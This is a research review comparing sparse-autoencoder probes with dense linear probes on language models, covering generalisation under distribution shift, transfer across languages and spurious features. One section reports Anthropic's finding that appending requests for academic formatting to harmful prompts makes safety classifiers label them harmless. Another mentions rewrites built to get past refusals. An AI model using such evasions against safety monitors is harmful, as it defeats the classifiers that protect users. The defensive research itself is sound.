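score = Σ_t a_t (h_t · v), where the weights a_t are the softmax of h_t · q over all tokens t

The softmax turns the products into positive weights that add up to 1. The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines how each token counts towards the label. If one token contains nearly all the evidence, the probe can give it nearly all the weight.

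They compared the methods on a random sample of 60 of their datasets, with k = 128:

| SAE probe | Dense baseline | Share of datasets where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of last token and max-pooled | Better of last token and attention-pooled | 8.7% |

In the last row, the validation data determined which version of each probe to use. Much of the apparent gain from pooling therefore came from comparing a probe that read the whole text with one that read only its end. SAE probes still won more often with pooling for both kinds of probe than with no pooling. The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, not 60, so a few datasets could change the result. These experiments were also in-distribution, so they don't show whether pooling helps either kind of probe under a shift.

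### Detecting harmful intent

In a March 2025 research post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested a single task in more depth. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a chat model. The label depends only on the request, so a harmful request remains harmful even if its wording gets the model to comply. They had expected probes on a few SAE features to generalise well, based on the usual argument for sparse probes.

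The harmful training requests came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, which are public datasets. The OOD requests came from other sources, including a set of harmless requests that chat models often refuse by mistake. The researchers also rewrote many of the requests. Some rewrites disguised harmful requests with wording meant to get past a model's refusals. Others kept the alarming text but asked the model to do something harmless with it. The researchers used some kinds of rewriting in training and held back others for the OOD test, preferring weaker disguises in training to make the test harder. This gave 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples.

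The probes read layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the instruction-tuned version of the model. Max-pooling over tokens worked best, but using only the token that ends the user's message worked about as well. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model gathers information about the request at that token, which would explain why pooling helped less here than in Anthropic's test.

The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the OOD data. The SAE probes did worse, in ways that depended on their size.

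A probe on a single feature couldn't fit even the training data well, which suggests that no one feature of these SAEs represents harmful intent. Smith and colleagues also trained probes on 2 to 50 features, selected either by the difference in class means or by an L1-penalised regression followed by refitting, with similar results. Probes on about five or more features closed most of the gap to the dense probe, and those on around 20 fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on new examples from the same source. On the OOD data, the SAE probes did distinctly worse while the dense probe hardly changed, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted.

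#### Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data

Smith and colleagues suspected that they were using the wrong SAEs. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on web-style text formatted as user prompts, and never on the model's own replies, so they might lack features specific to conversation.

The researchers trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones. Both approaches improved the probes by about the same amount, so they used fine-tuning, which took less compute. They also tried variations such as starting from different versions of the SAE, resetting some features so they could learn something new, and adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE's training data. None had an effect they could distinguish from noise. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe. The best single-feature probe came close to the dense probe in some cases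 but didn't match it.

#### Probes on the reconstruction

A sparse probe can fail because it uses too few features or the wrong ones. To test whether the SAE also discards relevant information, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of the activations h. This probe isn't limited to a few features, so it misses only the reconstruction error.

The table shows how much worse these probes did than a probe on the raw activations.

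| SAE | Training data | In-distribution test data | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On in-distribution data, the SAE's reconstruction is almost as good as the original activations. On out-of-distribution (OOD) data, the gap is about 27 times its in-distribution size for the original SAE and 16 times for the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning reduced the OOD gap here by only about a fifth. Someone who evaluated the SAE only on in-distribution data would conclude that it loses nothing important.

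Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAE discards relevant information. Alternatively, the probe on ĥ may have learned a different direction from the probe on h, one that fits the training data equally well but transfers badly. Retraining both probes on labelled OOD examples would distinguish the two explanations, because the probe on ĥ would still do worse if the information were missing.

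#### What might have gone wrong

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern a probe can learn: noise that exists only in the training examples, spurious correlations, and the true signal. Both kinds of probe had enough data to avoid fitting the noise, since both were nearly perfect on new examples from the same source. The OOD gap must therefore come from how much each relies on the true signal versus spurious correlations.

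They offer three explanations for why the SAE probes struck a worse balance. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't make a sparse probe work. If it is one, the SAE might have learned the component concepts imprecisely or missed some. The SAE might also represent the spurious patterns as well as the true ones, so that sparsity wouldn't favor the true ones. They guess that a mixture of these is responsible. The first explanation would be a problem for SAEs in general, while better training might fix imprecise or missing features.

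The SAE probes had almost no room to beat the dense probe, which scored 0.999. A task on which dense probes fail under shift would have given them a better chance. The researchers had also used SAE features to find and remove formatting differences between HarmBench and Alpaca before training, a use of SAEs covered in a later section. Without this step, the dense probe might have learned those differences and generalised worse. The larger SAE probes were still good detectors on the OOD data, but they did worse than the dense probe, which needs less compute.

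The test and negative results from other groups led the team to give SAE research a lower priority. By contrast, SAE probes performed better in a trial on production data, covered in a later section.

### Answerable and unanswerable questions

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) chose to study whether a question can be answered from the information given, a concept that takes different forms in different settings. They trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them, and tested them on four other datasets. IDK has questions in the same style as SQuAD, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage. Equation is synthetic and gives the values of some variables, then asks for a result that may depend on an unknown one. Celebrity asks for a person's age, which the model can answer only if the person is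 famous.

The model was an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope SAEs of 131,000 features on layers 20 and 31.

#### A different way of choosing features

The other two studies used the difference in class means to pick features. Heindrich and colleagues instead fit a separate classifier to each feature, with only a slope and an intercept. They rank the features by accuracy in five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. They then test the top features individually on the other datasets.

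The two rankings can differ because the difference in means depends on how large a feature's values are. Suppose feature P has the values 0, 0 and 30 on three answerable questions and 0, 0 and 18 on three unanswerable ones. Feature Q is 1 on every answerable question and 0 on every unanswerable one. The difference in means is 4 for P and 1 for Q, so P ranks higher by that measure even though it barely separates the classes. Q ranks higher by accuracy because it separates them perfectly.

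The chance matches described in the previous section can't explain the results. With 2,000 balanced examples, an irrelevant feature's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the best of 131,000 independent irrelevant features would reach about 55%. The best real features reached about 80% on SQuAD.

The main results also use the features' pre-activations, the values before the JumpReLU threshold, because more features were informative that way. A pre-activation is linear in h, so a one-feature probe on it is a linear probe on the raw activations whose direction comes from the SAE. The labels only determine which direction to use and where to put the cut-off. These results therefore test whether the SAE's directions generalise, not whether its sparse code does. With the values after the threshold, the researchers found fewer useful features but reached the same overall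 conclusions.

#### Mixed results

On SQuAD itself, at layer 31, the dense probe was about 90% accurate, compared with 80% for the best SAE features. On the other datasets, neither was reliably better. Both the dense probe and several SAE features did well on Equation, and a few of the top SAE features matched the dense probe on IDK. On Celebrity, some SAE features did fairly well and the dense probe did badly, but the SAE features did badly on BoolQ. Results were worse overall at layer 20, where both kinds of probe did worst on Celebrity.

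The dense probe's accuracy was also unstable. When Heindrich and colleagues trained it on ten different random samples of SQuAD, its accuracy on the other datasets varied strongly, although the ten probes pointed in similar directions. A single dense probe is therefore an unreliable baseline under this kind of shift. The same problem applies in principle to the eight comparisons by Kantamneni and colleagues, each of which compares one dense probe with one SAE probe.

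When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they found a feature with more than 80% accuracy on that dataset, even where the SQuAD features had failed. At layer 20, the features that worked for BoolQ, Equation and Celebrity were different from those found on SQuAD. The SAE therefore still encoded answerability on the new data, and the SQuAD features failed because of how they were selected. There may still be no single feature that works on every dataset, because the SAE may have a separate feature for each kind of unanswerable question. In that case, a search on one dataset could not find them all.

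Groups of up to five features beat single features on SQuAD, but on the other datasets they didn't beat the best single feature and sometimes did worse. That best feature is hard to identify in practice, because someone with labels only from SQuAD can't tell which of the top features will transfer. The ranking on SQuAD gave some guidance at layer 31, where the top three features also generalised better than the rest, but in general this pattern didn't hold beyond the top feature.

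Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made results much more variable and often considerably worse. BoolQ's unanswerable questions all pair a passage with a question about a similar passage, so they cover only one way of being unanswerable. Rewording the instructions around the SQuAD passages did not affect either kind of probe, but neither could cope with new kinds of unanswerability.

The three studies compare as follows.

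| Study | Shift | How it chooses features | Result on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Eight datasets with harder sentences, other languages or altered names | Largest difference in class means | Dense probe usually better |
| Smith and colleagues | New sources of requests and new kinds of rewriting | Difference in class means, or L1-penalised regression | Dense probe nearly perfect, SAE probes worse |
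| Heindrich and colleagues | Four other question datasets | Cross-validated accuracy of each feature alone | Mixed, with both kinds of probe unreliable |

### Does the choice of layer matter?

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because dense methods did best there. A concept might be captured by one clear feature at layer 12 but spread over dozens at layer 20. A dense probe can combine many weak signals, so it would lose little accuracy at the wrong layer, but a probe on 16 features could lose a lot. This choice therefore favours dense probes, though perhaps only slightly.

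The answerability study gives some reason to take this seriously, since its results on Equation were much better at layer 31 than at layer 20. A fairer test would use validation data to choose a layer for each kind of probe on each task, but under a shift that choice would have the same problem as the quiver test.

### Newer SAEs

Most of the SAEs in these studies date from 2024, so better ones might reverse the results. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on the smaller Gemma-2-2B by comparing eight SAE designs, from the original 2023 ReLU type to the December 2024 Matryoshka SAE. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

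In October 2026, Noroozi and colleagues repeated the test with their own design, the matched-filter SAE. It applies a learned linear transformation to the activations, keeps the k features whose directions best match the result, and uses the same directions to reconstruct that result. On the 113 datasets, again with Gemma-2-2B, the matched-filter SAE was only marginally better than the TopK and Gemma Scope SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE with 32,000 features and an L0 of 40 was as good at layer 12 and better at layer 20. As Kantamneni and colleagues had found, a higher L0 made better probes, and the best matched-filter SAE on this benchmark kept 320 features, the most in that comparison.

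Earlier studies found that SAE probes don't consistently beat simple baselines, including under distribution shift. Noroozi and colleagues write that improved SAEs, including theirs, "have addressed these objections", but their experiments don't support so strong a claim. They ran the 113 datasets only under standard conditions and did no shift test. Their clearest gains were on 36 tasks from *SAEBench*, where the matched-filter SAE also beat "dense activations". That baseline was a probe on only the 1 to 32 most useful entries of the activation vector. Since single entries rarely mean anything on their own, it is much weaker than the dense probes in the three studies above.

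*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also raises doubts about using sparse probing to judge SAE quality. It compares normally trained SAEs with ones in which some components keep their random starting values throughout training. Probes that used only the single best feature were about as accurate on the partly random SAEs. The paper attributes this to chance matches among tens of thousands of features. High in-distribution accuracy from a one-feature probe is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned the concept, and still weaker evidence that the feature will work on new data.

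### Whether the concept is a feature at all

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the conclusion that Smith and colleagues drew from their probing test. In an online exchange with the DeepMind team, he argued that sparse probes might not generalise better than dense ones even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly into concepts that people understand. He saw the experiment as a test of whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and he thought the case for that idea had been fairly weak from the start. If the idea is false, the problem isn't specific to SAEs.

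One of the DeepMind authors replied that the change of priorities rested on several failures, not only this test. The author would have accepted SAE probes that did slightly worse, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. The author argued that either explanation counts against the practical usefulness of SAEs, since detecting harmful intent is a task people care about.

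The two sides can agree on the facts and still disagree. Suppose, for example, that the model's concept of a dangerous request agrees with the benchmark's labels 98% of the time. A perfect SAE would have a feature for that concept, and a probe on that feature would get 2% of the benchmark wrong. A dense probe trained on the labels could learn the benchmark's definition directly. The feature would be the better guide to what the model is doing, even though the dense probe could classify the benchmark more accurately.

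Artificial data, where the researcher knows the true features, can partly test the two sides against each other. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trained a logistic regression for each of the 4,096 most frequent features in such a dataset to predict from the activations whether the feature was present. The average F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, was 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Every concept in this dataset is a true feature by construction, so a mismatch between human labels and the model's concepts can't explain the gap. Current SAEs therefore fall short even when the true features are well defined.

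That supports the DeepMind team's suspicion about the quality of their SAEs, but it doesn't refute Marks, because a perfect SAE on artificial data also wouldn't have to outperform dense probes under a shift. The logistic regressions were also trained on two million labelled activations, far more than most people building a probe would have, and tested in-distribution. Barin-Pacela and colleagues likewise don't see the successes of dense probes as a reason to abandon sparse coding.

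### How strong the baseline should be

The result of each comparison depends on how well the researchers built the dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found several times that promising SAE results disappeared when they improved the baseline, and they argue that researchers should put equal effort into both methods.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested several probe designs on the benchmark's datasets with at least 128 examples, using the same Gemma-2-9B model. Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression had a median AUC of 0.944 on these datasets, while attention-based probes reached 0.969. A probe design found by AlphaEvolve, a system that automatically searches for better programs, beat the logistic regression by 3.1 percentage points on average. An SAE probe that only matched the 2025 logistic regression baseline would therefore trail the best dense probes.

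The paper's own linear probe had a median of only 0.814, so the paper used the earlier logistic regression as the reference for linear methods. The two linear classifiers differed by 0.13 on the same datasets. An SAE probe with an AUC of 0.90 would have easily beaten the paper's linear probe but clearly lost to the logistic regression.

If a plain classifier beats an SAE on some task, and nobody examines the classifier's direction to understand the model, Marks counts it as a loss for interpretability methods in general, because the task didn't need them. If the better method is itself a way of interpreting the model, he counts it as a loss for SAEs alone. He considers it a fairer test of interpretability to let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a probe may use. Neither the covariate-shift comparison nor DeepMind's probe experiments did this.

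## Tests across languages and text formats

A request for help with a biological weapon is as dangerous in Korean as in English. If an SAE has a feature for the request itself, and not only for its English wording, a probe trained on English examples should also work on Korean ones. Translation changes nearly everything about an example except its label, so it is a good test of whether features represent concepts. It is also one of the few tests on which SAE probes have beaten dense probes.

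### Anthropic's early result

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an October 2024 research note from Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained an SAE probe and a dense probe on synthetic prompts to tell harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. One test set consisted of synthetic prompts translated into several languages, including Korean and Hebrew, and into base64, which encodes text as an unreadable string of letters, digits and symbols. On this set the SAE probe had an AUC of 0.96 and the dense probe 0.90, a wider gap than on the same prompts before translation.

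Misspelling had a similar effect in one example. The dense probe changed its classification of a student's harmless question about recovering from pneumonia when the question was written in text-message shorthand. The SAE probe classified both versions as harmless.

Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat these results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting. That caution is justified because they studied only one task, and the SAE behind the 0.96 result was trained on a "90% bio mix", so it probably had finer biology features than a general-purpose SAE would. On a test set labelled "human" rather than synthetic, raw activations did slightly better than features, and the extra biology text in the SAE's training data didn't help.

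The dense baseline was also the max-pooled kind that the previous section described as weak. That weakness might matter more after translation, because Base64 and less common languages usually take more tokens to express the same content, and the maximum of a noisy number tends to rise with the number of tokens. A pooled raw vector can therefore drift because the text got longer, while a feature that is zero on most tokens drifts less. This may explain part of the 0.06 gap. Bricken and colleagues suggest that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of probe, but they didn't test it.

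They also found an effect of text format that is unrelated to language. Chat models learn from text in which tags mark the user's and the assistant's turns. Good results required the training text for the model, the SAE and the classifier to follow the same tagging convention. The dense probe also needed consistent tags, but only across the training text for the model and the probe, because it doesn't use an SAE.

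### Toxicity in several languages

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, ran a larger test on a public dataset of texts labelled toxic or not toxic. They used Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version, with Gemma Scope SAEs at layers 9, 20 and 31. The paper reports results for English, Spanish, Russian, German and Chinese, but its data description lists French instead of German.

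Their probe differs from those in the previous section. For each feature, they sum its values over all the tokens in a text and then binarise the sum, setting it to 1 if it exceeds 1 and to 0 otherwise. A feature with the values 0.3, 0, 0.9 and 0 on four tokens has a sum of 1.2 and becomes 1. A logistic regression then uses all 16,000 or 131,000 features, so the arguments for probes on a handful of features don't apply.

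The table shows F1 scores for the base model. The last column gives the Jaccard overlap between the 20 most important features of the English-trained probe and those of the probe trained on the test language. This is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on the test language | Overlap of top 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
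| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 0.061 |

The English-trained probe scored 9% to 31% lower than probes trained in the target language. On Chinese, it scored only slightly above chance, which is about 0.5 on balanced data. Instruction tuning raised these transfer scores by at most 0.024.

Retraining, the method proposed in the first section for locating a failure, points fairly clearly to the weights learned on English, which were wrong for the other languages. Probes trained on each language did well, so the SAE codes still carried information about toxicity. An overlap of 0.061 means that the English and Chinese lists had only about two of their 20 features in common.

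That doesn't prove that the English weights relied on English-only features. Gallifant and colleagues also tested the texts translated into English, and the scores hardly changed, at 0.708 for German and 0.593 for Chinese. The paper describes this test inconsistently, but if it applied an English-trained probe to English translations, the language of the text can't explain most of the loss. The texts may have come from different kinds of sources, or annotators may have had different ideas of what counts as toxic. Translation can also make insults milder.

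#### How the dense probe did

The abstract reports that SAE features outperformed the baselines, which were a word-count classifier (TF-IDF) and a dense probe on the last token. For multilingual toxicity, however, the appendix's average scores for the SAE and dense probes are nearly tied. In twelve comparisons across two models, three layers, and original or translated text, the SAE probe was ahead in seven and behind in four, and the gap never exceeded 0.014. At layer 20 of the base model, the scores on the original texts were 0.794 and 0.792. The SAE probe used every token, so a dense probe that did the same might well have outscored it.

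Selecting a few features didn't hurt performance much either. Probes on the ten features with the largest difference in class means averaged 0.79 at layer 31 of the base model, compared with 0.766 for the full set. According to the paper, such small sets do better on average and vary less, although the full set has the highest peak scores. Binarisation may not be a general improvement, since Kantamneni and colleagues' probes got worse when they applied the same threshold to their own pooled features.

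#### Thirteen languages and no classifier

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen language models, used the same 13-language toxicity collection with an even simpler method. It ranked features by how much more often they fire anywhere in a toxic text than in a clean one, and kept the top one to ten. A text counts as toxic if any of these features fires on any token, so there are no weights to learn. This rule reached an F1 above 0.90 on English.

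The English features worked well on Russian and French, less well on Arabic and Chinese, and worst on Amharic. Transfer was better in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The Qwen team concludes that performance declines as a language's linguistic distance from English increases.

Gallifant and colleagues' German result doesn't fit that account. German is much closer to English than Russian is, but the probe's score fell nearly three times as much on German. Scores on Chinese were poor in both studies, even though Qwen models are strong in Chinese, so differences in the toxicity data are again a plausible explanation. The two studies share a data source, so their agreement on Chinese is not independent evidence. The *Qwen-Scope* transfer scores are also optimistic, because each comes from whichever layer did best on the test texts. There was no dense probe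 for comparison.

### The "living room" feature

The toxicity studies measure how much performance drops but don't identify which features fail. Kantamneni and colleagues traced one failure, on the "living room" task with prompts translated into French, to a single feature.

They first tested whether the SAE probe relied on spurious features. For this task and two others on which SAE probes did badly under shift, they took the eight features whose mean activations differed most between classes. One language model described each feature based on the texts that activate it. A second model, OpenAI's o1, ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, with instructions to put features that looked spurious last. The researchers then built probes on the top-ranked feature, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

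If spurious features were the problem, shorter feature lists should have done better on the shifted data. Cutting the list from eight features to one raised the AUC by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on a logical-entailment task, but it didn't help on the third task, recognising politicians.

Since pruning recovered so little, they examined the top-ranked "living room" feature, whose AUC had fallen from 0.99 to 0.64. Its description was "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". They had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages and measured how strongly the feature fired on each version. It fired most on the English phrase and not at all on the French one.

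An AUC of 0.64 is still better than chance. A feature that stayed at zero on every test text would score exactly 0.5, so this one must have fired on some of the shifted texts, though the paper doesn't explore why. None of the other seven features did meaningfully better. Their AUCs on the shifted set ranged from 0.45 to 0.65, and the highest belonged to a feature described as firing on laboratory equipment, which o1 had ranked last. With 300 test examples, the difference between 0.65 and 0.64 is too small to matter.

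The description names a concept, but the feature detects something narrower, close to the English wording. One plausible reason is the sparsity constraint in SAE training. An SAE could represent the English phrase with two features, one for living rooms in any language and one for English. A single feature for the English phrase would represent the same information with one fewer active feature, which the constraint favors. An SAE with 131,000 features has room for many such combinations, and the common ones are the most likely to get their own feature.

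Kantamneni and colleagues didn't search the rest of the SAE for a French or language-neutral "living room" feature. Their result shows that the features chosen on English data failed, but the SAE may contain better ones. When Heindrich and colleagues searched for answerability features, as described in the previous section, they found good ones on the new datasets even where the originally chosen ones had failed.

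Some word-level features in the same model do appear to fire across languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) matches terms from different vocabularies by comparing their SAE codes in Gemma-2-9B, giving rare features more weight. In its multilingual test, about a quarter of the similarity between correctly matched terms came from features that fired on both the foreign term and its English counterpart, and whose descriptions tie them to a particular word or script. The "living room" feature may therefore be unusual, but one example isn't enough to tell how unusual.

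### How much features share across languages

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested many SAE features at once across languages and alphabets. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the two versions of a sentence have the same words and meaning and differ only in their characters. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features fired on the last token.

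The features active on an English sentence and on its Russian paraphrase had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. If 15 features fire on each text, which is typical for these SAEs, the paraphrases share about eight and the unrelated sentences three or four. The overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Texts that differed only in alphabet had an overlap of 0.73.

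Some features shared across languages may be useless to a classifier. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inspected features that fire consistently in at least four of six languages on reasoning problems. These features marked punctuation before the final answer, the verb that introduces it, and the start of a reasoning step. The paper inspected them at the token just before the answer, where such markers are expected, so the result doesn't show that content features are rarely shared.

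Karne's second test is more relevant to probing. It selects features that fire on both the English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatic descriptions refer to content, such as "Olympic athletes". It then counts how often they fail to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer (of 62) | Reworded English | Serbian, Latin alphabet | Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
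| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In later layers the features become more reliable in English and less reliable in Serbian, and the alphabet starts to matter. Karne notes that this order matches how common each form is on the web, where Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of pages and probably appears more often in Latin letters, but the study can't establish that as the cause. Karne acknowledges that the study somewhat overstates the gap because it picked features that had already fired on the English and Russian versions. A more general feature might also fire when the expected one doesn't, and a probe that included it would lose less. Karne trained no probes, so the miss rates don't convert directly into lost accuracy.

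The depth pattern agrees with other work. *Qwen-Scope* found the most overlap between the toxicity features of different languages in the middle layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found features tied to a single language mostly in the middle to late layers. Those features identified the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard language-identification tool. A middle layer therefore seems safer for a probe that must work across languages, though it is no guarantee. The "living room" feature came from layer 20 of 42, and the ten-feature toxicity probes of Gallifant and colleagues did better at layer 31 than at layer 20.

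### What the probe can learn from English data alone

A probe may not use a language-neutral feature even if the SAE contains one. Suppose the spam filter's SAE has one feature that fires on offers of money in English only and another that fires on such offers in any language. On English spam their values are 5 and 3, and on legitimate English mail both are zero, so either feature separates the training data perfectly. Ranking by the difference in class means puts the English-only feature first. A one-feature probe therefore uses that feature and gives every French offer a score of zero, the same as legitimate English mail.

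A probe that can use both features has a similar problem. The L1 penalty favours the feature with larger values, because it needs a smaller weight to produce the same score, and tends to reduce the redundant feature's weight to zero. The L2 penalty of a dense probe tends to spread weight over signals that agree in the training data, so the language-neutral one would probably get some weight. This may be part of why dense probes held up better on the shifted sets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

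Labelled examples in a second language would show which features transfer. Without them, one could translate the English training texts and keep only the features that fire on both versions. Karne selected features in much the same way, using English and Russian, but the selected features still missed between a fifth and a third of the Serbian sentences. The filter would therefore need to include every language the probe will be used on, or at least a similar one.

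## Spurious correlations and shifts between subgroups

A probe can do worse on new data even if every feature fires as it did in training and only the mix of texts has changed. For example, the spam filter from the first section treats a greeting by name as a sign of legitimate mail, so it does worse once many spammers use such greetings.

### Worst-group accuracy

An overall accuracy figure hides this weakness until the mix changes. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022), a paper on training classifiers with few attribute labels, defines a group as a pair g = (y, a), where y is the label and a is the spurious attribute. For the filter, y is spam or legitimate and a is whether the message greets its reader by name. Suppose the filter has these accuracies on the four groups:

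| Group | Accuracy | Share of old mail | Share of new mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam without a greeting | 98% | 48% | 5% |
| Spam with a greeting | 30% | 2% | 45% |
| Legitimate with a greeting | 98% | 48% | 45% |
| Legitimate without a greeting | 40% | 2% | 5% |

Its overall accuracy is 95.5% on the old mail and 64.5% on the new mail, though its accuracy within each group hasn't moved. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group, here 30%. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so no change in proportions can push it below that figure. A training method that aims for robustness therefore looks for the classifier f that solves

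minimise over f the maximum over g of E_g[ loss(f(x), y) ]

where E_g is the average over group g. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, in which a small group barely counts. In Waterbirds, a standard test that pastes photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, the largest training group has 3,498 images and the smallest has 56, according to *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025).

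Knowing the groups helps, but it doesn't always close the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that on Waterbirds, Group DRO, which trains on the worst group's loss, reaches 92.7% on average and 90.6% on the worst group. On CivilComments, a collection of toxic and non-toxic online comments, Group DRO reaches 89.9% on average and 69.0% on the worst group.

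The SAE comparisons in the previous two sections use AUC, accuracy or F1 over whole test sets, so a probe could have scored well in any of them while failing badly on a small group.

### The academic-formatting feature

Bricken and colleagues found a spurious correlation in the training data for their biological-weapons classifier by looking at examples that activated the features with the largest weights in their SAE probe. One feature with a large negative weight, which counted towards "harmless", fired on instructions about the length and typography of an academic paper, though such instructions shouldn't affect whether a request is classified as dangerous.

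The data explained the probe's weight on the feature. The feature fired on 10–15% of the examples in three of the synthetic datasets, and a strong majority of those examples were harmless. The probe's training data came from the same distribution as one of these datasets, so the link between the feature and harmlessness was real in that distribution. It was spurious only if the goal was a classifier that generalises.

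The researchers then set the feature to zero everywhere and retrained the probe. Its scores fell on most of the datasets, but the effect was neutral on two of the synthetic sets and the set labelled "human".

A drop like this doesn't show that removing the feature was a mistake, because removal lowers the score wherever the correlation still holds, and most of the synthetic datasets probably shared it. For example, a spam filter that ignores greetings and is right 88% of the time in every group would lose 7.5 points on the old mail and gain 23.5 on the new mail, compared with one that uses them. But the neutral result on the "human" data shows no sign of a benefit either.

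Removing a spurious feature can also lower accuracy, even on a balanced dataset, in which each label occurs equally often with each value of that feature. Khani and Liang (2020) proved this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* for linear regression with noiseless labels and more parameters than training examples. They also found that removal can make the model more susceptible to other spurious features. Their experiments on toxic comments and photographs of faces showed the same effects in non-linear models. A probe that loses the formatting feature might therefore rely on some other quirk of the synthetic prompts.

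#### Turning the feature into an attack

Bricken and colleagues used the feature to attack their own classifiers. They compiled three short requests for academic formatting from texts on which the feature fired strongly, then appended each request to each of 300 harmful prompts drawn at random from the training data. The original prompts all had high predicted probabilities of harm, but both the SAE probe and the dense probe classified almost all of the 900 variants as strongly harmless.

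The SAE probe gave its builders a readable list of the features it relied on, and one suspicious feature pointed to a weakness in both classifiers. The dense probe had learned the same spurious correlation from the same data, and no one had to inspect it to discover this.

For comparison, the researchers built an attack from the raw activations. They took the entries of the activation vector with the largest weights and found that many of the texts on which those entries were highest contained polite thanks. Appending such thanks to the harmful prompts had far less effect on either classifier, and the vast majority were still classified as "harmful". This is a weak baseline because single entries of an activation vector rarely mean anything. Running the whole dense probe over a large collection of texts and reading the ones with extreme scores would have been a better way to find its weaknesses,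 but the researchers didn't try it.

Anyone who knows the trick can use this attack without a search or access to the weights. A student might also trigger it unintentionally by adding such a request to a question. The next section covers attacks found by automated search.

Readable features helped the researchers find the weakness but did not prevent it. The probe's L1 penalty favors features that predict the training labels with small weights, and the formatting feature did that well. With max-pooling, appended text can't switch off the features that signal danger, so in that kind of probe the formatting feature must have outweighed them. The note reports no attack on the probe that the researchers retrained without the formatting feature, so it doesn't show whether removing the feature would have fixed the weakness.

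### Pruning features that look irrelevant

If a person or a language model can spot bad features from their descriptions, a natural fix is to delete those features before using the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this in the pruning test from the previous section, in which OpenAI's o1 ranked a probe's eight features by relevance. The setting favoured pruning because o1 was told to put spurious features last and was given a description of the coming shift, which someone building a real classifier rarely has.

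Even with that help, pruning raised the OOD AUC on the "living room" and entailment tasks by at most 0.052. On "living room", it recovered about a fifteenth of the AUC that the best feature had lost.

The February 2025 preprint contradicts itself about the third task, recognising politicians. Its main text states that the OOD AUC "increases" by 0.077 after pruning, but the next sentence concludes that the task needs all eight features, and the appendix counts it as the one on which pruning failed. Those two statements make sense only if the AUC fell, so "increases" is almost certainly a slip for "decreases". If so, pruning helped slightly on two tasks and hurt the third by more than it helped either.

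The individual "living room" features show why ranking by description recovered so little. One feature, described as firing on technical terms about computers and engineering, had an AUC of 0.92 on validation data and 0.45 on the French prompts. It looks spurious, and o1 ranked it seventh. But the feature o1 ranked third, which had the relevant description "mentions of rooms or enclosed spaces", also fell to chance, from 0.69 to 0.47.

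Kantamneni and colleagues write that o1's ranking of the features roughly follows their out-of-distribution AUC. The rank correlation is 0.75 for the first seven features but 0.17 for all eight, because the laboratory-equipment feature, which o1 ranked last, had the highest out-of-distribution AUC. They suggest that the feature's description was inaccurate or that the test set has a spurious quality of its own.

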